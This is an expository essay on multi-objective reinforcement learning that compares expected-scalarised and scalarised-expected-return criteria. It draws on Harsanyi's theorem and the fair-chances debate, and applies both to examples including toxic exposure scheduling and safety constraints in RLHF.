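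Tasks without a fixed end raise a further problem. Suppose an agent can either stop, for a reward of 1, or wait, for a reward of 0, and its utility is 1 if its return is above zero and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step never lowers its utility if it stops later, because even a heavily discounted reward is above zero. But an agent that reasons this way at every step never stops, so its utility is 0. The paper excludes such cases by requiring u to be Lipschitz, which means that u never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in returns. It leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough. In an undiscounted task with a fixed end, the paper's method can optimise any expected utility.

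### Algorithms for ESR

The augmented state makes the recursion correct but also makes the problem much larger, because the accrued reward can take a huge number of values. Peng and colleagues deal with this in Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI) by rounding each component of the accrued reward down to a point on a grid. They assume that small changes in returns cause only small changes in utility, and that the reward for each state and action is fixed, although the next state may be random. They then prove that RAVI finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, in a time of order

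|S|²|A|(dT²/δ)ᵈ.

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, d is the number of objectives, and δ is a change in returns small enough to keep the change in utility below ε. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of objectives. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by 16 for two objectives and by 1,024 for five. A search through every possible history would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

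RAVI had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons across two tasks, one with a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers and one that involves collecting resources while avoiding enemies. In the taxi task with five queues and the geometric mean as utility, RAVI scored 2.31. The best rival scored 1.18, and the other three scored 0.

The result for two queues, with the smaller component as the utility, is harder to explain. RAVI scored 3.00, while a simple method that spends a fixed time on each queue in turn scored 4.07. RAVI's other results suggest that a score of 5 was possible. It scored 5.28 with a different utility function, a kind of average that exceeds the smaller of two numbers by at most about 7 per cent, so the worse-served queue must have had about five trips. Part of the reason for the low score may be that the experiments used a coarser grid than the proof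 requires, but either way we can infer little about this run from the guarantee.

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that can handle larger tasks. For each action, the network predicts a probability distribution over future return vectors. To choose an action, the agent adds its accrued reward to each of these vectors, applies u to the totals and averages the results. This is the ESR formula with learned probabilities instead of known ones.

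In one test, the task of the cook who needs both fish and wood, their algorithm found a good policy in fewer than 100,000 steps, while an earlier method, MOCAC, needed more than 200,000 for similar results. Across all the tests, they gave the older methods twice as many steps and still report better policies from their own. Because one agent's experience can train another agent with a different utility function, they trained five at once on shared experience. The number of value combinations in a distribution again grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 21 possible values per objective, there are 441 combinations for two objectives and 9,261 for three.

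The paper claims that its method reaches an optimal policy if γK is below 1, where K is the largest ratio between a change in utility and the change in returns that causes it. This guarantee does not cover one of the tasks in the experiments, where K is 16 because utility is the product of three returns that each range up to 4.

The theorem behind the claim also seems to be wrong as stated. It implies that two futures with equal utility still have equal utility when the same reward precedes both. A counterexample uses the smaller component as u, a discount of ½ and a first reward of (0,2). The futures (2,0) and (0,2) both have utility 0, but putting the first reward before them gives (1,2) and (0,3), with utilities 1 and 0. The ordinary Bellman equation fails for the same reason. For now, the case for the algorithm therefore rests on its test results.

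### Accepting less of every objective

ESR's main drawback is that it can choose a policy with lower expected returns. In the delivery task it chooses a sure (1,1) over a coin toss that averages (2,2), so each household gets one parcel when it could have received two on average. This choice violates the ex ante Pareto principle, by which a policy is better if it has a higher expected return for every objective.

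The same thing happens with every continuous, increasing u that is not a weighted sum plus a constant. Some lottery then has an ESR value different from the utility of its average, **m**. If the lottery's value is lower, the agent prefers a certain return slightly below **m** in every objective to the lottery. If it is higher, the agent prefers the lottery to a certain return slightly above **m** in every objective. In both cases, the agent chooses the option with the lower average return in every objective.

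The second case occurs with u(x, y) = x² + y². An equal chance of (0, 0) and (4, 4) has an ESR value of 16, while a sure (2.5, 2.5) has a value of 12.5. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although its average return of (2, 2) is lower in both objectives.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A designer might hope for a cleverer criterion that is nonlinear and satisfies both independence and the ex ante Pareto principle. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that rules this out. His subject was social welfare, and the theorem concerns a group of people and an observer who judges what is best for the group as a whole. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three assumptions:

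- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

The conclusion is that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

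In reinforcement learning, the objectives take the place of the people, and the agent takes the place of the observer. Ranking lotteries by the expected return on one objective satisfies all four axioms, with the return itself as the utility. The third assumption becomes a slightly stronger form of the ex ante Pareto principle. By the theorem, an agent that satisfies this principle and the axioms must rank lotteries by **w**·E[G], with every weight positive.

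A lottery and receiving its average return for certain give every objective the same expected return, so the agent must be indifferent between them. If the agent satisfies the axioms, its utility function must therefore be a weighted sum plus a constant, by the same argument as for SER. The weights are positive because the agent must prefer more of any one objective when the others stay the same.

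A designer who wants a nonlinear trade-off therefore has to give up one of the two. SER with an increasing u satisfies the Pareto principle, because it looks only at average returns and prefers more of them. Unless it ranks those averages as a weighted sum would, it violates independence. ESR with a nonlinear u satisfies independence and violates the Pareto principle. (Under SER, the smaller component alone satisfies the principle only when every objective improves, since it is indifferent between (1,1) and (1,2). Adding 0.01(x + y) removes this exception.)

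Harsanyi saw his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Mongin and Pivato show that the theorem does not hold when people disagree about the probabilities, but this does not affect an agent that uses one set of probabilities for all its objectives. Economists have disagreed about which assumption to give up. Peter Diamond rejected independence for the observer, while others have rejected the ex ante Pareto principle. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

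### If there is only one episode

An average of two parcels each would matter a great deal to households that expected hundreds of deliveries. But with only one delivery, nobody receives the average, so it is less clear that ESR gives up anything worth having.

For some tasks, following the ex ante Pareto principle is clearly a mistake. Suppose the cook can have one fish and two pieces of wood for certain, or toss a coin for either four fish or eight pieces of wood. The toss averages two fish and four pieces of wood, twice as much of each, so under the principle the toss is better. But the cook has to make dinner once, which takes both fish and wood, and the toss never provides both. Fish and wood matter here only as means to a meal, so nobody loses anything when the cook turns down the higher averages.

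The principle is more plausible when the objectives are the interests of different people. Before the toss, both households might prefer an even chance of four parcels to one for certain. An agent that chooses (1,1) goes against both preferences, and it also delivers two parcels in total instead of four, however the coin lands. The lower total results from a utility function that gives no weight to the total, and a designer who cares about the total can change that function and still use ESR.

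Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle in cases with this structure, where the option with the lower expected value for everyone is much better for those who end up worst off. The rule in their title supports ESR here. The agent would choose (1,1) over (4,0) if it knew the coin would land heads, and (1,1) over (0,4) if it knew the coin would land tails, so it can choose (1,1) without knowing the result. The households, by contrast, agree only because they don't know the result. Once the coin landed, one of them would want the sure parcel. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself, because that chance no longer exists once the result is known.

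Part of the apparent sacrifice may also come from measuring each household's interest by its expected number of parcels. If parcels spoil and a household can use only one, a sure parcel is better for it than an even chance of four, so both households would prefer (1,1). Harsanyi's theorem also allows a preference for (1,1), because it requires a weighted sum of people's utilities, which need not be proportional to parcels. If a household's utility is the number of parcels it can use, the sum is 2 for the sure option and 1 for the coin flip. This is an ESR criterion with a nonlinear u, and it satisfies the Pareto principle applied to the households' own preferences.

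The smaller component cannot be defended in this way, because it is not a sum of one function for each household. Suppose the first lottery is an even chance of (4,4) and (0,0), and the second is an even chance of (5,0) and (0,5). Each household has an even chance of four parcels or none in the first lottery, and of five or none in the second. Both would therefore choose the second, whatever their attitude to risk, as long as they prefer five parcels to four. The ESR agent chooses the first, because the expected value of the smaller component is 2 there and 0 in the second, where one household always gets nothing.

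## When the utility really is of an average over many episodes

The usual defence of SER is that the agent will run its policy many times and the user cares about the average result. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) calls SER the correct criterion for such problems. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who wants to spend less time commuting. Driving is the best choice on average, although an accident occasionally makes it much slower.

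If only the average over N episodes matters, the outcome is the whole series of episodes, and the objective is

E[u((G₁ + … + G_N)/N)],

where Gᵢ is the return vector of episode i. This is an ESR objective, with a series in place of a single episode. If the episodes are independent and the agent uses the same policy in each, their average settles at E[G] as N grows. For bounded returns and a continuous u, the objective therefore tends to u(E[G]), which is SER.

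### From one delivery to many

Suppose the delivery agent tosses its coin N times and gets H heads. The first household averages 4H/N parcels and the second 4(N − H)/N, so the utility of the average is (4/N) × min(H, N − H).

With one delivery this is always 0. With two, the four equally likely results have averages of (4,0), (2,2), (2,2) and (0,4), so the expected utility is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. For any even N, let (N choose k) be the number of ways to get k heads. The expected utility is

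(4/N) Σₖ min(k, N − k) (N choose k)/2ᴺ = 2(1 − q),

where q = (N choose N/2)/2ᴺ is the probability that exactly half the tosses land heads. To get the right-hand side, note that the terms for k and N − k are equal, and that k(N choose k) = N(N−1 choose k−1), which turns the sum into half a row of Pascal's triangle.

| Deliveries | Probability of an even split | Expected utility of the average |
|---|---|---|
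| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 1.95 |

For large N, q is close to √(2/(πN)), so the coin's expected utility is about 1.6/√N below the SER value of 2. Getting within 0.01 of that value takes about 25,000 deliveries. The sure option C has a utility of 1 for any number of deliveries. The agent should therefore choose C for one delivery and the coin for four or more, and is indifferent for two or three.

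If the agent can choose A and B directly and remembers its last delivery, it can alternate between them, which is more reliable than tossing a coin. Each household then gets exactly two parcels per delivery on average after every even number of deliveries. For an odd number N, the agent can use C once, which brings the average utility to 2 − 1/N. No policy can do better than 2, because each delivery contains at most four parcels. This defence of SER therefore depends on the parcels the households actually get, not on any value in fair chances.

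### What independence requires of a series

The SER agent prefers C to A, but prefers A to C when a fair coin may replace either with B. If the outcome is a series, this mixture has two possible readings.

On one reading, a separate coin toss for each delivery decides whether the agent's option or B is used. Choosing A then gives an average near (2, 2) and choosing C gives one near (0.5, 2.5), so A is better. This does not violate independence, because a series that contains both A and B is a third series with its own utility, not a mixture of the series "always A" and the series "always B".

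On the other reading, a single coin toss at the start settles every delivery, so the result is a true mixture of series. "Always A or always B" has utility 0 whichever way the coin lands, while "always C or always B" has utility 1 or 0, which averages ½. The mixture with C is still preferred, as independence requires. The apparent violation came from treating one episode as the outcome when the user's utility depended on the whole series.

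SER gives both readings the same value, because the expected return is (2,2) whether the agent tosses the coin once or before every delivery. The usual justification for SER therefore requires many episodes that are also independent. Suppose a fault in the agent's map sends every parcel to the same household, and either household is equally likely to receive them. The utility of the average is then 0 after any number of deliveries, although the SER value is 2.

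Repetition is also not enough if each episode affects different people. A hospital may use the same treatment policy thousands of times, but each patient cares only about their own result. Likewise, if each delivery goes to a new pair of households, 100 coin tosses leave 100 households with four parcels and 100 with none, so no household receives the average of two.

### How much a limited number of episodes matters

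Researchers have studied the same gap in convex reinforcement learning, where the objective is a nonlinear function of how often the agent visits each state. This is a multi-objective problem in which each state has its own reward component, earned on every visit, so the return vector counts the visits. The standard objective applies the function to the expected visit frequencies, as SER does.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call this the infinite-trials objective, because it assumes infinitely many episodes. They compare it with a finite-trials objective, which applies the function to the frequencies observed in n episodes and then takes the expectation. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that is best for infinitely many trials loses no more over n trials than

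4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n).

Here S is the number of states, T is the length of an episode, and L limits how fast the function can change. The bound falls as 1/√n, but it can be very loose. With three states, six steps, L = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 146/√n. The loss cannot exceed 2 in this case, so the bound is uninformative until n is above about 5,300.

Their experiments, which are more informative about small numbers of trials, compared the best policies for one trial and for infinitely many on three small tasks, across 1,000 runs. In one task, the agent has six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The infinite-trials policy chooses at random in every state, so some of its runs are uneven. The single-trial policy uses the history of visited states to visit each state equally often in every run. Single-trial policies also did better at a risk-averse investment task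 and at copying an expert's state frequencies, which they matched exactly.

Mutti and colleagues give the agent its entire history. With three states and six steps, there are 729 possible state sequences. The accrued reward, here the number of visits to each state, would be enough, and it has only 28 possible values after six steps.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, add a lower bound that falls as 1/K for K trials, for functions that curve by at least some minimum amount everywhere. In one of their examples, an agent goes left or right once and stays there forever, and the aim is to minimise the sum of the squared long-run frequencies. If the agent chooses by a fair coin, the expected frequencies are ½ and ½, which gives a value of ½. But any single run gives 1, and averaging the frequencies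 over K runs gives an expected value of ½ + 1/(2K).

The delivery coin's gap shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N, because the smaller-component function has a kink where the two households are equal. If the utility were the product of the two averages, its expected value would be 4 − 4/N. After 100 deliveries, that is 1 per cent below its limit, while the expected value of the smaller component is 8 per cent below its own.

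Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference fades in tasks that never end. Santos and colleagues show that this depends on the task. The difference disappears in a single endless episode if the objective uses long-run frequencies without discounting and each policy eventually settles into the same set of states, wherever chance takes it at first. The difference can remain if an episode can get stuck in one of several separate parts of the environment, as in the left-or-right example. With discounting, it generally remains even when there is only one such part, because the early steps keep most of their weight.

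So a long episode can sometimes replace many short ones, but length alone does not guarantee this. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) consider discounted tasks in which only one run counts. They propose searching ahead from the agent's current situation instead of optimising the infinite-trials objective.

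### Toxic exposure over a day, a month and several years

Some consequences depend on a single step, others on an episode, and others on many episodes. Mertens and colleagues use exposure to toxic substances at work as an example. They match the harm a large dose can do within a day to a utility function for each step, the harm smaller doses can do as they add up over a month to ESR, and the harm a modest average dose can do over years to SER. Toxicologists also distinguish exposure of up to 90 days, which would be about three monthly episodes and so falls between ESR and SER.

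In their numerical example, a company assigns three employees to three tasks each day for 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus random noise. Without the noise, the doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
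| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each employee contributes a utility between 0 and 1, which falls along an S-shaped curve as their dose passes a limit of 25 for a day or 400 for a month. For a monthly dose D, the utility is 1/(1 + exp(0.02(D − 400))). The total utility is the sum over the three employees.

Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, and a fourth to maximise the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities. The per-step policy mostly left employees on the tasks that suited their skill. The ESR policy rotated them so that everyone's monthly total stayed near 400. The SER policy protected employees 1 and 2 and "sacrificed" employee 3, and the combined policy did so even more. The paper concludes that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need the company might not notice if it looked only at ESR.

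The company does need more staff or better protection. If you divide each employee's dose by one minus that employee's skill, the results always add up to 105 a day, the total toxicity of the tasks. Three equal monthly doses D must therefore satisfy D/0.25 + D/0.4 + D/0.8 = 30 × 105, so D is about 406. No schedule can keep all three employees below 400.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the criteria cause the different schedules. Without noise, three possible schedules compare as follows:

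| Schedule | Monthly doses of employees 1, 2 and 3 | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each on the task with the same number | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
| Equal doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 |
| Employee 3 on task 1, employee 1 on task 2, employee 2 on task 3 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 |

Because noise largely averages out over 30 days, each schedule has nearly the same value under ESR as under SER. Both criteria therefore favour sacrificing employee 3 over giving everyone equal doses. Unless something is missing from the published parameters, the ESR policy's fairness must come from the learning algorithm. The combined policy also looks suboptimal by its own measure, the product of the three utilities, on which the first schedule scores about 11 and the third about 8.

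The sacrifice happens because the utility function is S-shaped, so raising a dose that is already far above the limit barely lowers utility. A utility function that depended only on the dose of the worst-exposed employee would favour equal doses under either criterion.

The point about timescales does not depend on the experiment. A designer can handle every timescale by treating the whole series as the outcome and giving it a utility with terms for each day, each month and the long-run average. The expected value of that utility satisfies independence over series, but the agent may have to remember doses from earlier months to maximise it.

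### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. An episode is one prompt and its answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained two such models, one to score helpfulness and the other harm. The harm score, or cost, is positive for an unsafe answer and negative for a safe one.

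Their stated goal was to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost instead, with a margin they could add to tighten the limit. During training, the method raises the penalty on cost when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. The resulting objective is a constrained SER objective of the kind that violates independence.

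A deployed language model may answer millions of prompts, so its average cost will be very close to the expected value. But the repeated-use defence also requires that the average is what matters, and a very safe answer to one person does not help another who gets dangerous instructions. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its answers are unsafe.

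The way Dai and colleagues train the cost model makes the averaging even harder to justify. The score is roughly the log-odds that a human annotator would call the answer harmful. A score of −10 means the answer is almost certainly safe, and a score of 5 means it is more than 99 per cent likely to be harmful. Lowering the first score further would barely reduce the expected number of harmful answers, yet it would allow another answer to have a higher cost without raising the average.

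Peng, Guo and colleagues replace each negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, and the average is zero only if every answer is safe. Their method, RePO, maximises helpfulness minus a penalty on this average, and the penalty grows as long as unsafe answers remain. For a fixed penalty, this part of the objective is ESR, because the nonlinear step comes before the average. An ordinary weighted sum of helpfulness and cost would also satisfy independence, but the −10 would still offset the 5.

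They tested both methods on two small language models:

| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the average cost is far below the limit of zero, but the cost model still classifies between 9 and 23 per cent of answers as unsafe. RePO has a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from stopping safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. A more direct test started from a model whose average cost was already acceptable, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make the model safer, whereas training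 with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Later work often keeps the expected-cost limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adopts it for the same practical reason as Dai and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model will probably meet its constraint. This helps if a violation might not show up in a limited sample of answers, but if the constraint is on an average, safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

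Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that an expected cost can miss rare catastrophes. They compare a model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's and aim for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. If the reference model's answers always cost −1, a model with costs of −10 and 5 has a better average but fails this test.

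The protection still allows the new model to be unsafe as often as the reference model is. Because the comparison pools costs over all prompts, it also allows more dangerous answers to some prompts if answers to others become safer by enough to keep the overall distribution no worse. Protecting each user would require a separate limit for each prompt.

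## The defence from fair chances

Averaging over many episodes justifies SER only if the same people share in the whole series. A different defence, which applies even to a single episode, is that a fair chance of getting something is worth having, even for those who then lose.

The standard example comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one unit of an indivisible good, and two people have equal claims to it. The result is (1,0) if the first person gets the good and (0,1) if the second does. Because the claims are equal, the government is indifferent between the two. It could give the good to the first person outright or toss a fair coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both people what Diamond called a "fair shake".

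Independence rules this preference out, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either.

The example appeals to ex ante fairness, which is fairness in people's chances or expected amounts before the uncertainty is resolved. Ex post fairness is fairness in what they end up with. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak requirements of ex ante fairness are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

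### The coin in the delivery task

Suppose the four parcels in the delivery task come in a sealed crate, so the agent can only choose A = (4,0), B = (0,4), or a coin toss L between them. If utility is the smaller component, SER ranks L above both A and B, which is Diamond's preference, while ESR ranks all three equally.

The same happens with any utility function that is strictly concave and symmetric, meaning that it treats the households alike. Symmetry makes u(4,0) equal to u(0,4), and strict concavity then gives

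u(2,2) > ½u(4,0) + ½u(0,4) = u(4,0).

The left side is the coin's SER value and the middle is its ESR value. So the SER agent prefers the coin to either delivery, and the ESR agent is indifferent. (The smaller component is not strictly concave, because it rises in a straight line when both returns grow in proportion, but it satisfies the inequality here.)

An ESR agent might still toss the coin to break the tie, but it would stop if tossing meant losing any food. An SER agent may be willing to lose a lot of food. With u(x, y) = √x + √y, delivering the full crate of four parcels to one household is worth 2, and tossing a coin for a crate of k parcels is worth √(2k). The agent therefore prefers the coin toss whenever k is greater than 2, so it would sacrifice almost half the food to toss the coin.

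Different utility functions also imply different ideas of a fair chance. Suppose the first household can receive a crate of four parcels but the second has room for only one parcel. If the agent serves the first household with probability p, the expected returns are 4p and 1 − p. The smaller return is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.2. Their product, 4p(1 − p), is highest at p = ½, and this holds for crates of any size. Maximising the smaller return therefore equalises the expected amounts, while maximising the product equalises the chances. In Diamond's example both people want the same good, so equalising the chances also equalises the expected amounts.

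### Harsanyi's objections

Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen thought that independence might be acceptable for a person's private choices but wrong for a society's. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it applies more strictly to a society's choices. People may be careless with their own interests, but officials act for others, who are entitled to expect stricter reasoning from them. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

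Sen replied in 1976 that a stricter standard of rationality need not include independence. In *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, Sen (1977) called Harsanyi's criticism "interesting and important" but still rejected it. According to Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Sen seems to have been especially troubled that Harsanyi's framework excludes the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours whatever is best for the worst-off. The delivery agent's utility function is a version of that principle.

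Sen and Harsanyi disagreed about what strictness requires, so asking how strict officials should be does not settle the matter. A better question is why anyone should obey independence. The usual reason is that only one of a gamble's possible results can happen. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) illustrates this with a bottle of wine and a steak. Someone who likes the two equally may prefer half of each, because they go well together, but a coin toss for one or the other never provides both. What would have happened on tails therefore seems irrelevant to the value of what happens on heads. Diamond considers it relevant, because a household that gets nothing after a fair toss had a real chance, unlike a household that the agent never considered.

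Harsanyi also argued that even if chances mattered, an official's coin toss would add nothing to them. Accidents of birth and life already distribute advantages at random, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal reply that society should draw lots only while it is indifferent between the options, and that it may no longer be indifferent after nature's lottery. They imagine that transplants are free of cost and risk and one person's organ fails. Society could accept this, or it could pick someone at random and force that person to swap organs with the patient. A utilitarian who adds up utilities is indifferent, since one person has a failed organ either way. Epstein and Segal hold that the second draw makes things worse, because everyone had an equal chance in nature's draw.

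This reply depends on the time from which chances are measured. Suppose the army must draft one of two people, only one of whom has green eyes. A rule of drafting whoever has green eyes looks like a fair lottery if chances are measured from before the two were born, but like plain discrimination if they are measured afterwards. Epstein and Segal leave the starting point open, so their theory does not determine whether this rule is as good as a coin toss.

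In reinforcement learning the designer sets the starting point, because SER takes the expectation from the beginning of the episode. The value is the same whether the chance comes from the agent or the environment. If traffic blocks the road to one household, with equal probability for each, and the agent delivers to the other, SER gives this a value of 2, as it would if the agent had tossed a coin. This is consistent with Harsanyi's view that an artificial draw adds nothing to a natural one.

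The probabilities must describe real chances, though. Suppose the agent always serves the house with the lower number, and its designer, who doesn't know the numbers, gives each household a probability of one half. The calculated average is (2,2), but one household had no chance of being served. Drawing lots also protects against favouritism, which a fixed rule does not, even if its author didn't know whom it would favour. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at the trial of a seaman who had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. He held that the crew should have drawn lots, both because this was fairest and because it guards against partiality.

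### Making the draw part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome tried to reconcile preferring the coin with the independence axiom. He proposed that the coin leads to "the first person gets it after a fair draw" or "the second person gets it after a fair draw", which are different outcomes from a person getting the good without a draw. If each outcome with a fair draw has a utility of 1 and each without one has a utility of 0, the coin has an expected utility of 1 and giving the good away outright has 0, so the government prefers the coin without violating independence.

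The danger of redescribing outcomes is that it can explain away every violation of independence, so that no preferences would violate the axiom. For example, the SER agent in the delivery task prefers C = (1,1) to A, but reverses this preference when a coin flip may replace either one with B. Someone could defend the agent by saying that "A when B was possible" is a different outcome from A.

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Having had a fair draw may be such a difference, whereas having received the parcels on a Tuesday normally is not. This gives the axiom some content again, but that content depends on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and Harsanyi and Diamond disagree on that judgement. If Harsanyi is right that a draw adds no fairness, the two descriptions refer to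 the same outcome, and Diamond's preference violates independence.

The defence also faces a logical difficulty, which Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, reports that Broome himself noticed. Whether an allocation is fair can depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so fairness may not be a property of a single outcome. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that yields "the first person gets it after a fair draw" with certainty. That lottery cannot exist, because a draw that is certain to favour the first person is not fair. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's view requires a careful description of outcomes, but notes that this leaves open whether any redescription can accommodate the view without contradiction.

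For a learning agent, Broome's proposal amounts to adding a third reward. Let d be 1 if the agent delivers according to a fair toss and 0 otherwise, and let the utility of an episode be min(x, y) + 0.5d. Under ESR the coin now has an expected utility of 0.5, between A at 0 and C at 1. Independence holds for lotteries over the three-component returns, and the impossible lottery is not a problem because the environment never produces it.

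This works only if the toss is an event on which the reward can depend. If the agent randomises inside its policy, choosing A half the time, an episode that ends in A has the same history as one from an agent that always chooses A, so any reward based on that history is the same for both. The reward must also depend on whether the delivery matched the result of the toss, or the agent could collect it by tossing a coin and ignoring the result.

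Some benefits of a draw are ordinary consequences and need no redescription. Karni mentions, for example, that a fair military draft may improve recruits' morale and performance. An ESR agent can account for this like any other effect.

### A welfare function that values the coin

Epstein and Segal give up independence for society and ask what could replace it. They still assume that each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences are continuous and respect the ex ante Pareto principle. They then add two requirements:

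- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not matter which of them gets a probability of one third and which gets two thirds, and likewise for any other split.
- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, an equal mixture is better than either.

They prove that preferences meet all these conditions exactly when society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that the midpoint between two equally good points is better than both. Because the function applies to expected utilities, this ranking is SER with people as the objectives.

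If parcels measure each household's utility, a symmetric example for two households is

W(x, y) = λ(x² + y²) + 2xy,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. When λ reaches 1, W becomes (x + y)² and ranks options by the total number of parcels, as a utilitarian would. Lower values penalise differences between the households. With λ = 0.1, the options from the delivery task have these values:

| Option | Average return vector | W |
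|---|---|---|
| A | (4,0) | 1.6 |
| C | (1,1) | 2.2 |
| ½A + ½B | (2,2) | 8.8 |
| ½C + ½B | (0.5, 2.5) | 3.15 |

When λ is below 1/7, the agent prefers C to A but prefers the mixture containing A to the one containing C, which violates independence. When λ is above 1/7, the agent prefers A to C, so there is no reversal in this pair, but it still violates independence by preferring the coin to A.

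Many utility functions that would give Diamond's preference fail mixture symmetry, including the smaller of two components. This utility is 1 for both (1,5) and (3,1), but a mixture with one quarter of the first is (2.5, 2), worth 2, while a mixture with three quarters is (1.5, 4), worth 1.5. The product of two positive averages satisfies mixture symmetry because xy is quadratic, but the product of three does not. That product is 8 for both (1,1,8) and (2,2,2), but a mixture with one quarter of the first is worth about 10.7 and a mixture with three quarters is worth about 10.2. A designer who accepts Epstein and Segal's argument therefore has reason to use SER but to avoid some of its usual utility functions.

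They defend mixture symmetry by arguing that indifference between two options shows that the competing claims balance, so giving one side better odds would be a bias. This is convincing when the options mirror each other, as A and B do, but less so when they are (1,5) and (3,1). They refuse to extend the principle to three lotteries, because the extended version would make randomising worthless. They say only that they do not accept Harsanyi's basic claim that lotteries do nothing for fairness. Their theorem shows that someone can value fair chances and still have orderly preferences, but it does not show that fair chances matter.

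### Fairness in people's own preferences

Karni thinks Diamond's coin should be treated as a procedure for allocating a good, even though it looks like a gamble. He therefore takes procedures as the outcomes and lets each person have a utility for every procedure. Independence then applies to lotteries that determine which procedure society will use, rather than to the coin flip itself.

A person's utility need not be proportional to their chance of winning. In Karni's example, the first person gets the good with probability α, and the two people's utilities are √α and √(1 − α). These add up to 1 if either person is certain to get the good, and to about 1.41 if α is one half. Harsanyi's theorem still holds for lotteries over procedures, so society maximises a sum of utilities, which here is largest when a fair coin decides who gets the good.

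The square root alone does not show that people care about fairness, because someone who cared only about their own hopes could have the same utility. Karni's other example separates the two motives. Three patients have equal claims to the only available kidney. One lottery gives them chances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first patient's chance is the same in both, so Epstein and Segal's theory implies that she is indifferent. Karni allows her to prefer the second lottery because it treats the other two patients more fairly, and he points out that researchers could test this by asking people.

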